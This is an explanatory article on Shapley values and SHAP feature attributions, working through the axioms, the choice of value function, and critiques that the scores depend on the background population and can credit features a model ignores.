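# Critiques of Shapley values as measures of feature importance: dependence on the data distribution and agreement with human judgement

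## What is a Shapley value, and how does it score a model's features?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members according to how much each one adds. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what people can earn by working together. Most machine-learning practitioners now meet it through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods and a software package that apply the rule to a trained model. The model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, take the place of the members, and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. Each feature receives one number, its attribution, which users read as that feature's share in the prediction.

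Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, count SHAP among the importance measures that industry and academia use most. It also has persistent critics, whose complaints are easier to follow after seeing how SHAP values are calculated.

### Dividing a payoff

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which assigns a payoff $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$ (any subset of the players). The empty coalition has a payoff of zero.

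Suppose three musicians earn nothing when they play alone. Musicians 1 and 2 earn 800 as a duo, 1 and 3 earn 600, 2 and 3 earn 400, and the full trio earns 900. If the musicians join the band one at a time, each musician's marginal contribution is the increase in earnings when they join. This depends on who has already joined, so a musician's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all six possible orders.

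| Order of joining | Musician 1 adds | Musician 2 adds | Musician 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 |

Writing out every order soon becomes impractical, since ten players have more than 3.6 million of them. The usual formula groups the orders by which players come before player $i$:

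$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For musician 1 the sum is $\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(800)+\tfrac16(600)+\tfrac13(500)=400$, as in the table. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

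This is one idea of fairness among several. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn 800 without the third, yet the Shapley value gives them only 700 between them. If the split had to give every pair at least what it could earn without the third musician, the only possible split would be 500, 300 and 100.

### The four axioms

The case for the Shapley value rests on a uniqueness theorem. The theorem concerns four conditions, or axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists under their usual names:

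- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns, $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

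The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four on every game. (Shapley's own list had three axioms, because one of them combined efficiency with the null-player condition.)

The proof starts with a simple game that assigns an amount $c$ to any coalition that includes every member of some group $R$, and zero to every other coalition. Players outside $R$ are null players, so they get zero. Players inside $R$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is $c/|R|$. Any game is a sum of simple games like this one, so additivity determines every player's share.

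The musicians' game, for example, is the sum of a game worth 800 to the group {1, 2}, one worth 600 to {1, 3}, one worth 400 to {2, 3}, and one worth −900 to the full trio, which brings the total down from 1,800 to 900. Musician 1 gets half of the 800, half of the 600, and a third of the −900, which again comes to 400. This argument relies mostly on additivity, which is also the axiom whose relevance to features critics most often question.

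### Turning a model into a game

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a machine-learning model is not itself a cooperative game. A cooperative game can go ahead with some players missing, as when a band plays without its drummer, but a model that takes ten inputs usually cannot run on seven. Applying the Shapley formula to a prediction $f(x)$ therefore requires first deciding what the model would output if only some features were known.

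Some early methods retrained the model on every subset of features. This requires $2^n$ models for $n$ features, and the scores describe all of them together instead of the one being explained. SHAP and related methods keep the original model. They give features in the coalition $S$ their actual values $x_S$ and fill in values for the unknown features $\bar S$ using a rule, of which there are three main kinds.

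The baseline value function takes the missing values from a single reference input $b$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function draws them at random from a background distribution, usually a sample of real data, without regard to the known features, and averages the model's outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Many papers call this version interventional. Drawing the unknown features this way breaks any correlation they have with the known features but keeps their correlations with each other. Averaging baseline attributions over many baselines drawn from the background distribution gives the same result.

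The conditional value function draws the missing values only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If a person's height is known to be two metres, the conditional rule fills in weights from people of that height, while the marginal rule fills in weights from people of any height.

A toy example in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the choice matters. A removal company's model recommends hiring (output 1) only if an applicant is male and lifts well, and otherwise rejects (output 0). Among past applicants, 50% were men who lifted well, 40% were men who did not, and 10% were women, none of whom lifted well. The output to explain is for a man who lifts well, and the reference input for the baseline row is a woman who does not lift well.

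| Value function | Neither known | Sex known | Lifting known | Both known | Attribution to sex | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The middle columns are the payoffs. When the only known fact is that the applicant lifts well, the marginal rule draws a sex from the whole pool, which is 90% male, so the average output is 0.9. The conditional rule averages over only the applicants who lift well, all of whom are men, so the average is 1. The two features play the same role in the model, since both are required for an output of 1. The unequal scores in the lower rows come from the data. Almost every applicant is male, so being male does little to set this applicant apart from the average.

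In the two lower rows the attributions add up to 0.5 and not to the prediction of 1. The payoff with no features known is the average prediction, and SHAP reports that number separately as a base value $\phi_0$:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_n$$

The attributions therefore sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Merrick and Taly subtract the base value from every payoff so that an empty coalition has a payoff of zero, as is conventional in game theory. This does not change the attributions.

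### What SHAP defines and what it computes

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defines its scores with the conditional value function. Conditional averages are hard to estimate because few or no rows of data will match a given input exactly on several features at once. In Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, Lundberg and Lee therefore approximate conditional averages with marginal ones, which are equal to them under the assumption that the features are independent.

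The two versions give the same scores when features are independent, but can differ when features are correlated. Researchers disagree about which version is right, partly because the conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation is a better definition than the conditional version.

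Papers also differ on which formulation is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional formulation as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the marginal one as the most common. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis also describe the marginal formulation as the most common and add that the most popular software packages compute it.

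The rule can vary even within the SHAP package. Its explainer for tree models uses the marginal rule by default if the user supplies a background dataset, for which the developers suggest 100 to 1,000 random rows. Otherwise, it uses the number of training examples that went down each branch of the tree, which roughly approximates the conditional rule. Readers who see "SHAP values" in a paper often cannot tell from the name alone which quantity the authors computed.

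### The linear case

For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses into something simple. Let

$$f(x)=b_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$$

and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background distribution. With only the features in $S$ known, each unknown feature contributes its average:

$$v(S)=b_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j$$

Independence enters at this step. It ensures that learning the values in $S$ does not shift the expected values of the other features, so the conditional and marginal rules give the same $v(S)$. Now add feature $i$ to the coalition. Its mean drops out of the second sum and its actual value enters the first, so the payoff changes by $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. The change is the same whichever features are already known. An average of identical numbers is that number, and so

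$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

The attribution is the coefficient times the distance of the value from its mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that the marginal rule gives this formula even when the features are correlated. The conditional rule needs independence. The base value is the average prediction, $b_0+\sum_j\beta_j\mu_j$. (Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the intercept alone, which is correct only if the terms $\beta_j\mu_j$ sum to zero.)

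Say a credit model adds 2 points for each year an applicant has held a job, and the average applicant has held one for 3 years. Someone with 5 years gets an attribution of +4 for job tenure. Someone with exactly 3 years gets zero, however large the coefficient. Even in a model this simple, a SHAP score depends on the mean $\mu_i$ of whichever group of people the analyst chose as background, as well as on the model's coefficient $\beta_i$, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model responds to a feature.

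### SHAP's "consistency" property

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three properties of their own instead of the classical axioms. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the base value to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution does not fall.

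Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate consistency with two small decision trees that score the risk of a disease. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10 points. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives fever and cough 30 points each under Model A. Under Model B, it gives cough 35 points and fever still 30, as one would hope.

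An older technique, the Saabas method, follows the tree from the top and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. This is equivalent to using only one order in which the features join. Model A splits on fever first and Model B splits on cough first, so the Saabas method gives cough a credit of 40 in Model A but only 25 in Model B. This violates consistency, because Model B relies more on cough.

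The property is a version of what Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, calls strong monotonicity. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that has it. Lundberg and Lee state that symmetry is redundant in their setting, so their three properties are enough to identify the Shapley value uniquely. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this is wrong. A rule that always adds the features in one fixed order also has all three properties, and for the product of three interchangeable features it gives nearly all the credit to whichever comes last. Requiring symmetry as well excludes such rules and makes the Shapley value unique again.

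Consistency compares two models against the same background distribution, and does not cover one model against two distributions. Suppose 90% of the population now has a cough, while fever still affects half and the two symptoms occur independently. For Model A and the same patient, cough's attribution drops from 30 to 6 and fever's rises from 30 to 38. SHAP is still consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense. This is an example of distributional inconsistency, in which the size, sign or order of the attributions changes although the model and the input stay the same.

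### Two objections

Each score so far is local, meaning it applies to a single prediction. To get a feature's global score, analysts usually average the absolute values of its local scores over the whole dataset.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticize using either kind to measure importance, on both mathematical and human grounds. The mathematical objection concerns the choice of value function. Shapley's theorem picks out one way to divide the payoff of a given game, but the analyst chooses the game, including the background distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning when several games are available for the same prediction. If the scores for one model and one person can change with the people that person is compared with, it is unclear in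 what sense they measure a feature's importance to the model.

The other objection is that the scores may not match human judgement or help people make decisions. Lundberg and Lee proposed that a good explanation should agree with one given by a person who understands the model, and they ran small user studies to test this. Critics reply that few studies have followed, and that the axioms are no substitute for them, since a division of credit can satisfy every axiom without matching anyone's judgement of what mattered. Even if people divided the credit exactly as SHAP does, seeing its scores might not improve their decisions.

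## Does the same prediction get the same scores in a different population?

The effect of the population on SHAP scores is easiest to see when the features are independent, because the marginal and conditional rules then give the same scores. The choice between them therefore cannot cause any difference.

### Two features that matter equally

Take a model that outputs 1 if a person has both of two features and 0 otherwise, $f(x)=x_1x_2$, and apply it to someone who has both. Feature 1 occurs in a fraction $p_1$ of the population and feature 2 in a fraction $p_2$. With neither feature known, the average output is $p_1p_2$. With only feature 1 known it is $p_2$, with only feature 2 known it is $p_1$, and with both known it is 1. Feature 1 therefore adds $p_2-p_1p_2$ if it joins first and $1-p_1$ if it joins second. Averaging the two orders gives

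$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-p_1)(1+p_2),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-p_2)(1+p_1)$$

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Average output | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The model and the person are the same in all three rows. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives $\phi_1-\phi_2=p_2-p_1$, so the rarer feature always gets the higher score. The two features have the same effect in the model, since losing either one would reduce this person's output to 0.

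The removal company's hiring model has the same form. Its applicants were 90% male and 50% good lifters, so the formula gives 0.075 to sex and 0.475 to lifting. Merrick and Taly report the same scores for QII, an earlier method that draws each unknown feature separately. IME, another earlier method, treats every possible value as equally likely and gives each feature 0.375.

The scores also depend on the population when the model adds the features instead of multiplying them. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model adds two independent features that each equal 1 or 2, and the person has a 2 on both. If a share $p$ of the population has a 2 on the first feature and a share $q$ has a 2 on the second, the features' scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$.

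They also show that making a model respond more strongly to a feature can lower the feature's score. Suppose $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the person has $x=2$. A model that adds $\sqrt{x}$ to its output gives $x$ a score of about 0.032. A model that adds $x$ instead is more sensitive to the feature throughout this range, but the score is 0 because 2 is the population average. This doesn't violate SHAP's consistency property, because the feature's contribution to the coalitions shrinks.

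### When the average passes the person

In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average, so changing the population can reverse the score's sign. In the earlier credit model, an applicant with 5 years in a job got +4 for job tenure because the average was 3 years. If the lender opens a branch in a town where the average is 7 years and uses local applicants as the background, the same applicant gets −4. Job tenure now appears to have hurt the application, although another year in the job would still add 2 points.

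The total of the scores changes too, by an amount that is easy to work out. Pliatsika (2026), in *We need to explain our explanations*, derives it from the efficiency axiom. Each total is the prediction minus the average output over the background set, so subtracting the total for one set, $D_2$, from the total for another, $D_1$, cancels the prediction:

$$\sum_i\phi_i(D_1)-\sum_i\phi_i(D_2)=\mathbb{E}_{D_2}[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[f(X)]$$

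If job tenure is the only feature whose average differs between the two towns, the average credit score is 8 points higher in the second town, so the applicant's attributions add up to 8 points less there.

The formula does not determine how the change is divided among the features. In the first and last rows of the table above, the average output is 0.16 and the attributions total 0.84, but the features rank in opposite orders. Pliatsika suggests that comparing a student first with classmates who got an F and then with those who got an A+ would reverse the signs of the feature contributions. For a student whose grade lies between the two, the formula guarantees only that the total changes sign. Scores of +5 and −1, for instance, could become +1 and −5, which reverses the sign of the total but not of either score.

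Pliatsika also changed the background on US census data, using a logistic regression that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The person was a 28-year-old woman with an associate's degree and a full-time federal job, who earned less than that. Schooling got a much higher score when the background was full-time federal employees with at least an associate's degree than when it was the whole population. The average level of schooling differs between the two groups, so her distance from it does too. The stated purpose was to learn how a higher degree would affect her salary. Neither score shows this, and entering a higher degree and running the model again would be more direct.

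### The reply: compared with whom?

Merrick and Taly accept that the scores depend on the background and argue that they should. A marginal score averages comparisons with single reference individuals, so they treat an attribution as part of the answer to why this person got this output when the reference group got a different one. According to work they cite in cognitive psychology, people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and what counts as normal depends on who is asking. To explain why grading software gave a student a B+, for example, they recommend comparing the student's work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with the whole class.

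On this reading, the table of two features is consistent. This person differs from the population mainly in having feature 1 when feature 1 is rare and feature 2 is common, and mainly in having feature 2 when the frequencies are reversed.

Merrick and Taly illustrate the approach with a model of loan defaults trained on data from Lending Club, a US lender. A high-income applicant had a predicted default risk of 0.28, which was too high to qualify for a loan. The average risk was 0.14 among all applicants and 0.05 among those the model would accept. Compared with all applicants, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 after rounding. Compared with accepted applicants, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. The second comparison seems closer to what a rejected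 applicant would want to know, and the first would suggest that three of the features had nothing to do with the rejection.

The baseline can also hold fixed what the person cannot change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that has the applicant's own age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change, such as education. They concede that users must do extra work to choose a baseline and keep it in mind when reading the scores, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

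Some reference groups are plainly bad. In a model of who earns more than $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly drew each unknown value uniformly from its possible range. Nearly all of one person's attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. That person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data. But a uniform draw almost never lands on exactly zero, so the method compared the person with an unrealistic population in which almost everyone had capital gains. When the reference group was the real data, the attribution to capital gains was −0.03.

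Even a sensible comparison group can be too mixed for an average to be useful. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. When they compared it with the whole dataset, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. But the hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its attributions were strongly positive against some reference hours and strongly negative against others, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the individual attributions, or grouping the references that give similar attributions and reporting each group's average.

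### Sampling noise

The contrastive reply accounts for differences between reference groups, but not for differences between two runs that are supposed to use the same group. Analysts rarely use all their data as background, because every extra row requires more model evaluations. They take a sample, often of 100 rows, and a different sample gives somewhat different scores.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained several kinds of model on four datasets, held each model fixed, and explained the same people five times, each time with a different sample of 100 training rows. They compared every pair of runs for each person and counted a pair as unstable if its lists of the three highest-scoring features differed by more than a benchmark, which they set by randomly perturbing a common ranking. On the German Credit data,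 replacing one of the three features was enough to exceed the benchmark. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest rates of unstable pairs.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Unstable pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

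On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. The top feature was much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes, where each person's usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

In one German Credit case, the model predicted a 0.94 probability that an applicant was a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This case was extreme. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

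The scores changed much less than the rankings. Hwang and colleagues also measured the overall distance between the two sets of scores in each pair, and with 100 rows almost no pair exceeded the benchmark for that measure. Several features often have nearly equal scores, so a small shift can reorder them. A reader may notice a near tie from the sizes of the scores, which a ranked list alone doesn't show.

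Kernel SHAP can also sample coalitions at random, and Hwang and colleagues caution that their design does not fully separate the effect of this sampling from that of the choice of background rows. But Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, which form 1,024 coalitions, and the computing budget covered all of them. The background sample therefore probably caused most of the instability on that dataset.

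Using more background rows generally reduces the differences, as expected if they come from sampling. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of unstable pairs fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to about zero with the full training set as the background, though the decline was not always steady. However, explaining the predictions for 9,000 people once with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and 1,600 rows require roughly sixteen times as many model evaluations.

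A confidence interval can show whether a sample of reference individuals is large enough. A marginal score is an average over those individuals, so Merrick and Taly calculate its margin of error as they would for any other average. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of references, so halving it takes four times as many. In the bicycle example, a sample of 100 gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15, which was too wide to establish the sign. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. In the Lending Club example, the margins were at most 0.0007, far too small to explain changes of 0.02 or 0.03. Those changes come from using a different reference group, so more data would not remove them.

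Scores can be repeatable and still describe the wrong population. One common shortcut replaces the background data with 100 cluster centres, each standing for many similar rows. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the scores much more repeatable. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of the resulting top-three lists differed by more than the benchmark from those calculated with the full training set, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The cluster centres form a different population from the one they summarise, so Hwang and colleagues treat the background distribution as part of the quantity being estimated.

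Pliatsika ran two experiments with images of handwritten digits. In one, SHAP highlighted noticeably different pixels for the same digits and the same network when given two random samples of 100 background images. That difference is sampling noise. In the other, the background was either images of 1s and 7s or images of 5s and 8s. The highlighted pixels changed again, but this time they reflected different comparisons. One set showed what distinguishes a particular 7 from other 1s and 7s, and the other showed what distinguishes it from a 5 or an 8.

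### When nobody knows the population exactly

A lender may want to compare an applicant with everyone who will apply next year but not know how common each feature is in that group. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) calculate the range of scores that this uncertainty allows. They assume that the classifier's output and all features are 0 or 1, and that the features are independent, so one probability per feature describes the whole population. They give each probability an interval rather than a fixed value.

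In the two-feature model, feature 1's score is $\tfrac12(1-p_1)(1+p_2)$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, this score ranges from 0.28 (at $p_1=0.6$, $p_2=0.4$) to 0.48 (at $p_1=0.4$, $p_2=0.6$). Feature 2's score has the same range, so either feature could rank first.

The highest and lowest scores always lie at such corners, where every probability is at one end of its interval. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a SHAP score is a polynomial in which no probability is squared. The score therefore changes at a constant rate as one probability moves and the others stay fixed, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of that probability's interval.

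Their smallest example of a reversed ranking is a classifier that accepts a case if at most one of three features is present. The case being explained has none of them. The first two features each occur in half the population. If the third occurs in three quarters of the population, it scores 0.25 and the others score 0.19 each. If it occurs in one quarter, it scores 0.08 and the others score 0.15 each.

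Checking all the corners is feasible for a few features, but the number of corners doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million for 20. There is probably no general shortcut, because Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. The problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, for which a single SHAP score is quick to compute once the probabilities are fixed. The proof uses a decision tree whose score can reach the threshold only if a network has a small set of points touching every link. Deciding whether such a set exists is a well-known hard problem. Deciding whether a score could be positive in one permitted population and negative in another is also NP-complete, as is deciding whether it could be zero. Deciding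 whether one feature ranks at least as high as another in every permitted population is coNP-complete, which is hard in a closely related sense.

The researchers tested the framework on 20,640 California housing records, after converting the eight features and the house price to 0 or 1. The model was a decision tree with 80% accuracy. To simulate having limited data, they took five samples of a given size, estimated how common each feature was from the median of the five, and allowed for an error of one standard deviation either way. They then calculated the scores of 20 records at all 256 corners, which are the combinations of the features' lowest and highest estimated frequencies.

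For 10 of the 20 records, the full ranking depended on which corner was correct, even when each of the five samples contained 12.8% of the data. When each contained 6.4%, the three highest-ranked features depended on the corner for 4 records. For one record, samples of 0.4% left it uncertain whether income or closeness to the ocean ranked first, but samples of 6.4% showed that closeness to the ocean did.

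These counts are not probabilities. Income ranked above the ocean at only 4 of the 256 corners, and a corner requires every estimate to be off by a full standard deviation at once. Cifuentes and colleagues also acknowledge that the independence assumption fits the data badly, since two of the eight features are longitude and latitude, which are strongly related in California. Still, the experiment shows that some rankings depend on population figures that a modest sample can't estimate precisely, while others stay the same under every permitted error.

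### When the user is never told the group

Merrick and Taly add a condition to their reply, which is that the person receiving the explanation should deliberately choose the reference group. Much ordinary use of SHAP does not meet this condition, because the analyst or the software picks the group. According to Hwang and colleagues, people typically see the result as a ranked list of the features that mattered most. An applicant who reads that job tenure lowered their score, but doesn't know the reference group, cannot tell whether their tenure is short compared with other applicants, with successful applicants, or with people in the town where the lender collected its data.

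Even a careful reader can't always tell that the population has changed. A different base value is a clue, but in the two-feature example, the populations with opposite rankings have the same base value of 0.16. The model, the person, the prediction and the total would also be the same, so the user would have no way to detect the change.

The choice of reference group can also hide a feature's influence. If everyone in the group has the same value for a feature as the person being explained, that feature gets a score of zero, which is how Sundararajan and Najmi leave age out of a loan explanation. A lender could do the same with sex by comparing a rejected woman only with other women, however heavily the model relied on sex. The scores would correctly explain how her result differed from other women's, but that is not what she had asked.

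In an artificial example from Pliatsika, a survival show accepts, wait-lists or rejects contestants. Among those with mid-range muscle mass, it wait-lists all the men but only the taller women. When one rejected woman in this range is compared with all contestants, muscle mass gets the highest score and gender also scores high. To answer her agent's question about why she wasn't wait-listed, Pliatsika compares her only with wait-listed contestants. Gender then becomes the main reason, and muscle mass contributes nothing. The second analysis also explains a different output, whether the model chooses "wait-list", so the new comparison group isn't responsible for the whole change. Even so, someone investigating discrimination could reach different conclusions from the two sets of scores.

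A universal default, such as always comparing with the training data, would spare users from having to choose a comparison group. Pliatsika objects that fixing the group also fixes the question being answered, which may not be the user's, and instead proposes a disclosure card that names the group. A default would at least stop a lender from choosing whichever comparison looks best. But two lenders who train on different applicants could still give the same person different scores from identical models, and the student with a B+ would be compared with the whole class.

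## Should a feature that the model ignores receive credit?

When features are correlated, as height and weight are, the marginal and conditional rules can assign different credit for the same prediction, even with the same background data. The difference is easiest to see for a feature that the model never uses.

### Two scores for an unused feature

Suppose a model has two inputs, outputs the first and ignores the second, so that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Each feature equals 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, and the person in question has a 1 on both. Let $q$ be the probability that someone with feature 2 also has feature 1:

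$$q=P(X_1=1\mid X_2=1)$$

The features are independent if $q=0.5$ and always occur together if $q=1$. The payoffs are as follows.

| Features known | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | $q$ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row, where the marginal rule draws feature 1 from the whole population and the conditional rule draws it only from people who have feature 2. Averaging over the two orders of joining gives marginal scores of 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The conditional scores are

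$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12(1.5-q),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(q-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac12(q-0.5)$$

At $q=0.9$, the feature that determines the output scores 0.3 and the ignored feature scores 0.2. Janzing and colleagues use the extreme case, $q=1$, in which both score 0.25, so the ignored feature gets as much credit as the other. If the features rarely occur together, the ignored feature gets a negative score, for example −0.2 at $q=0.1$.

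Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model ignores without violating the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model. In the conditional game, feature 2 raises the payoff from 0.5 to $q$ when it joins first, so it isn't a null player.

### The case against conditional scores

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the axioms should apply to the model itself. In their version of the null-player axiom, a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal and baseline scores meet this condition, but conditional scores do not. They worry about this particularly in fairness audits, where a company might exclude a feature from its model as required, but a conditional score could still make the model appear sensitive to it.

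They found the same effect in a linear model of how diabetes progressed in 442 patients. They fitted the model with Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and it kept only three of the ten features. The other seven still received non-zero conditional scores.

Estimating conditional averages from data adds a separate problem. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over the patients who matched on the known features. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, any one feature identifies that patient. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, so every feature gets an equal share overall. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave all ten features identical scores. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be. But better estimates would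 not remove the credit for unused features, since the scores of 0.3 and 0.2 above come from exact probabilities.

Sundararajan and Najmi also say that conditional scores violate additivity, but their example is less convincing. They explain the model $y^2$ with $y$ as the only player, the model $x$ with $x$ as the only player, and the sum of the two models with both as players. The scores for $y$ don't add up because the set of players changes between games. They would add up if both features were players in all three games.

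Janzing and colleagues object on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Entering a different height does not change the weight already entered. To measure the effect of an input, they therefore set it to a value and leave the distribution of the other inputs alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ marks a value set from outside rather than observed, this gives

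$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal payoff. Conditioning on height would also shift the distribution of weight, so the resulting change in output would combine the effects of both inputs. Janzing and colleagues conclude that later researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately moved it away from the right quantity. Their argument covers only how inputs cause the program's output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that this leaves out any causal links between the features in the real world.

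They also ran experiments on linear models, some with simulated data and some with measurements from smartphone sensors. The marginal scores were closer to the true contributions than the conditional scores were. But they calculated the true contributions with the same formula that gives the marginal scores of a linear model, so the experiments show how far the conditional scores depart from the marginal ones, not which kind is right.

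### The case for conditional scores

The main argument for crediting unused features is that a model can discriminate by a characteristic it does not use. Redlining is the classic case: US lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, which excluded many Black applicants. Suppose that in the worked example an output of 1 means refusing a loan, feature 1 is living in a certain district and feature 2 is belonging to a protected group. With $q=0.9$, the lender refuses 90% of the group and 10% of everyone else. Group membership receives a marginal score of 0 and a conditional score of 0.2.

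Kumar and colleagues connect this reading of the scores to earlier work by Adler and colleagues, who treat a feature as influential if the model can recover its information from other features. On that view, a feature matters if its information affects the output, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make the strongest case for conditional scores. They compared two neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the census data and had similar conditional scores, but the marginal score for sex was zero in one of them. Any effect of sex on who gets a favourable prediction is nearly the same in both networks, but a marginal score of zero would not reveal it.

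Conditional scores can also suggest proxy discrimination without establishing it. In the loan example, group membership would still score 0.2 if feature 1 were a history of missed payments instead of a district. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) notes that a feature's potential to act as a proxy does not show that the model uses it, or that its use leads to worse treatment of the protected group.

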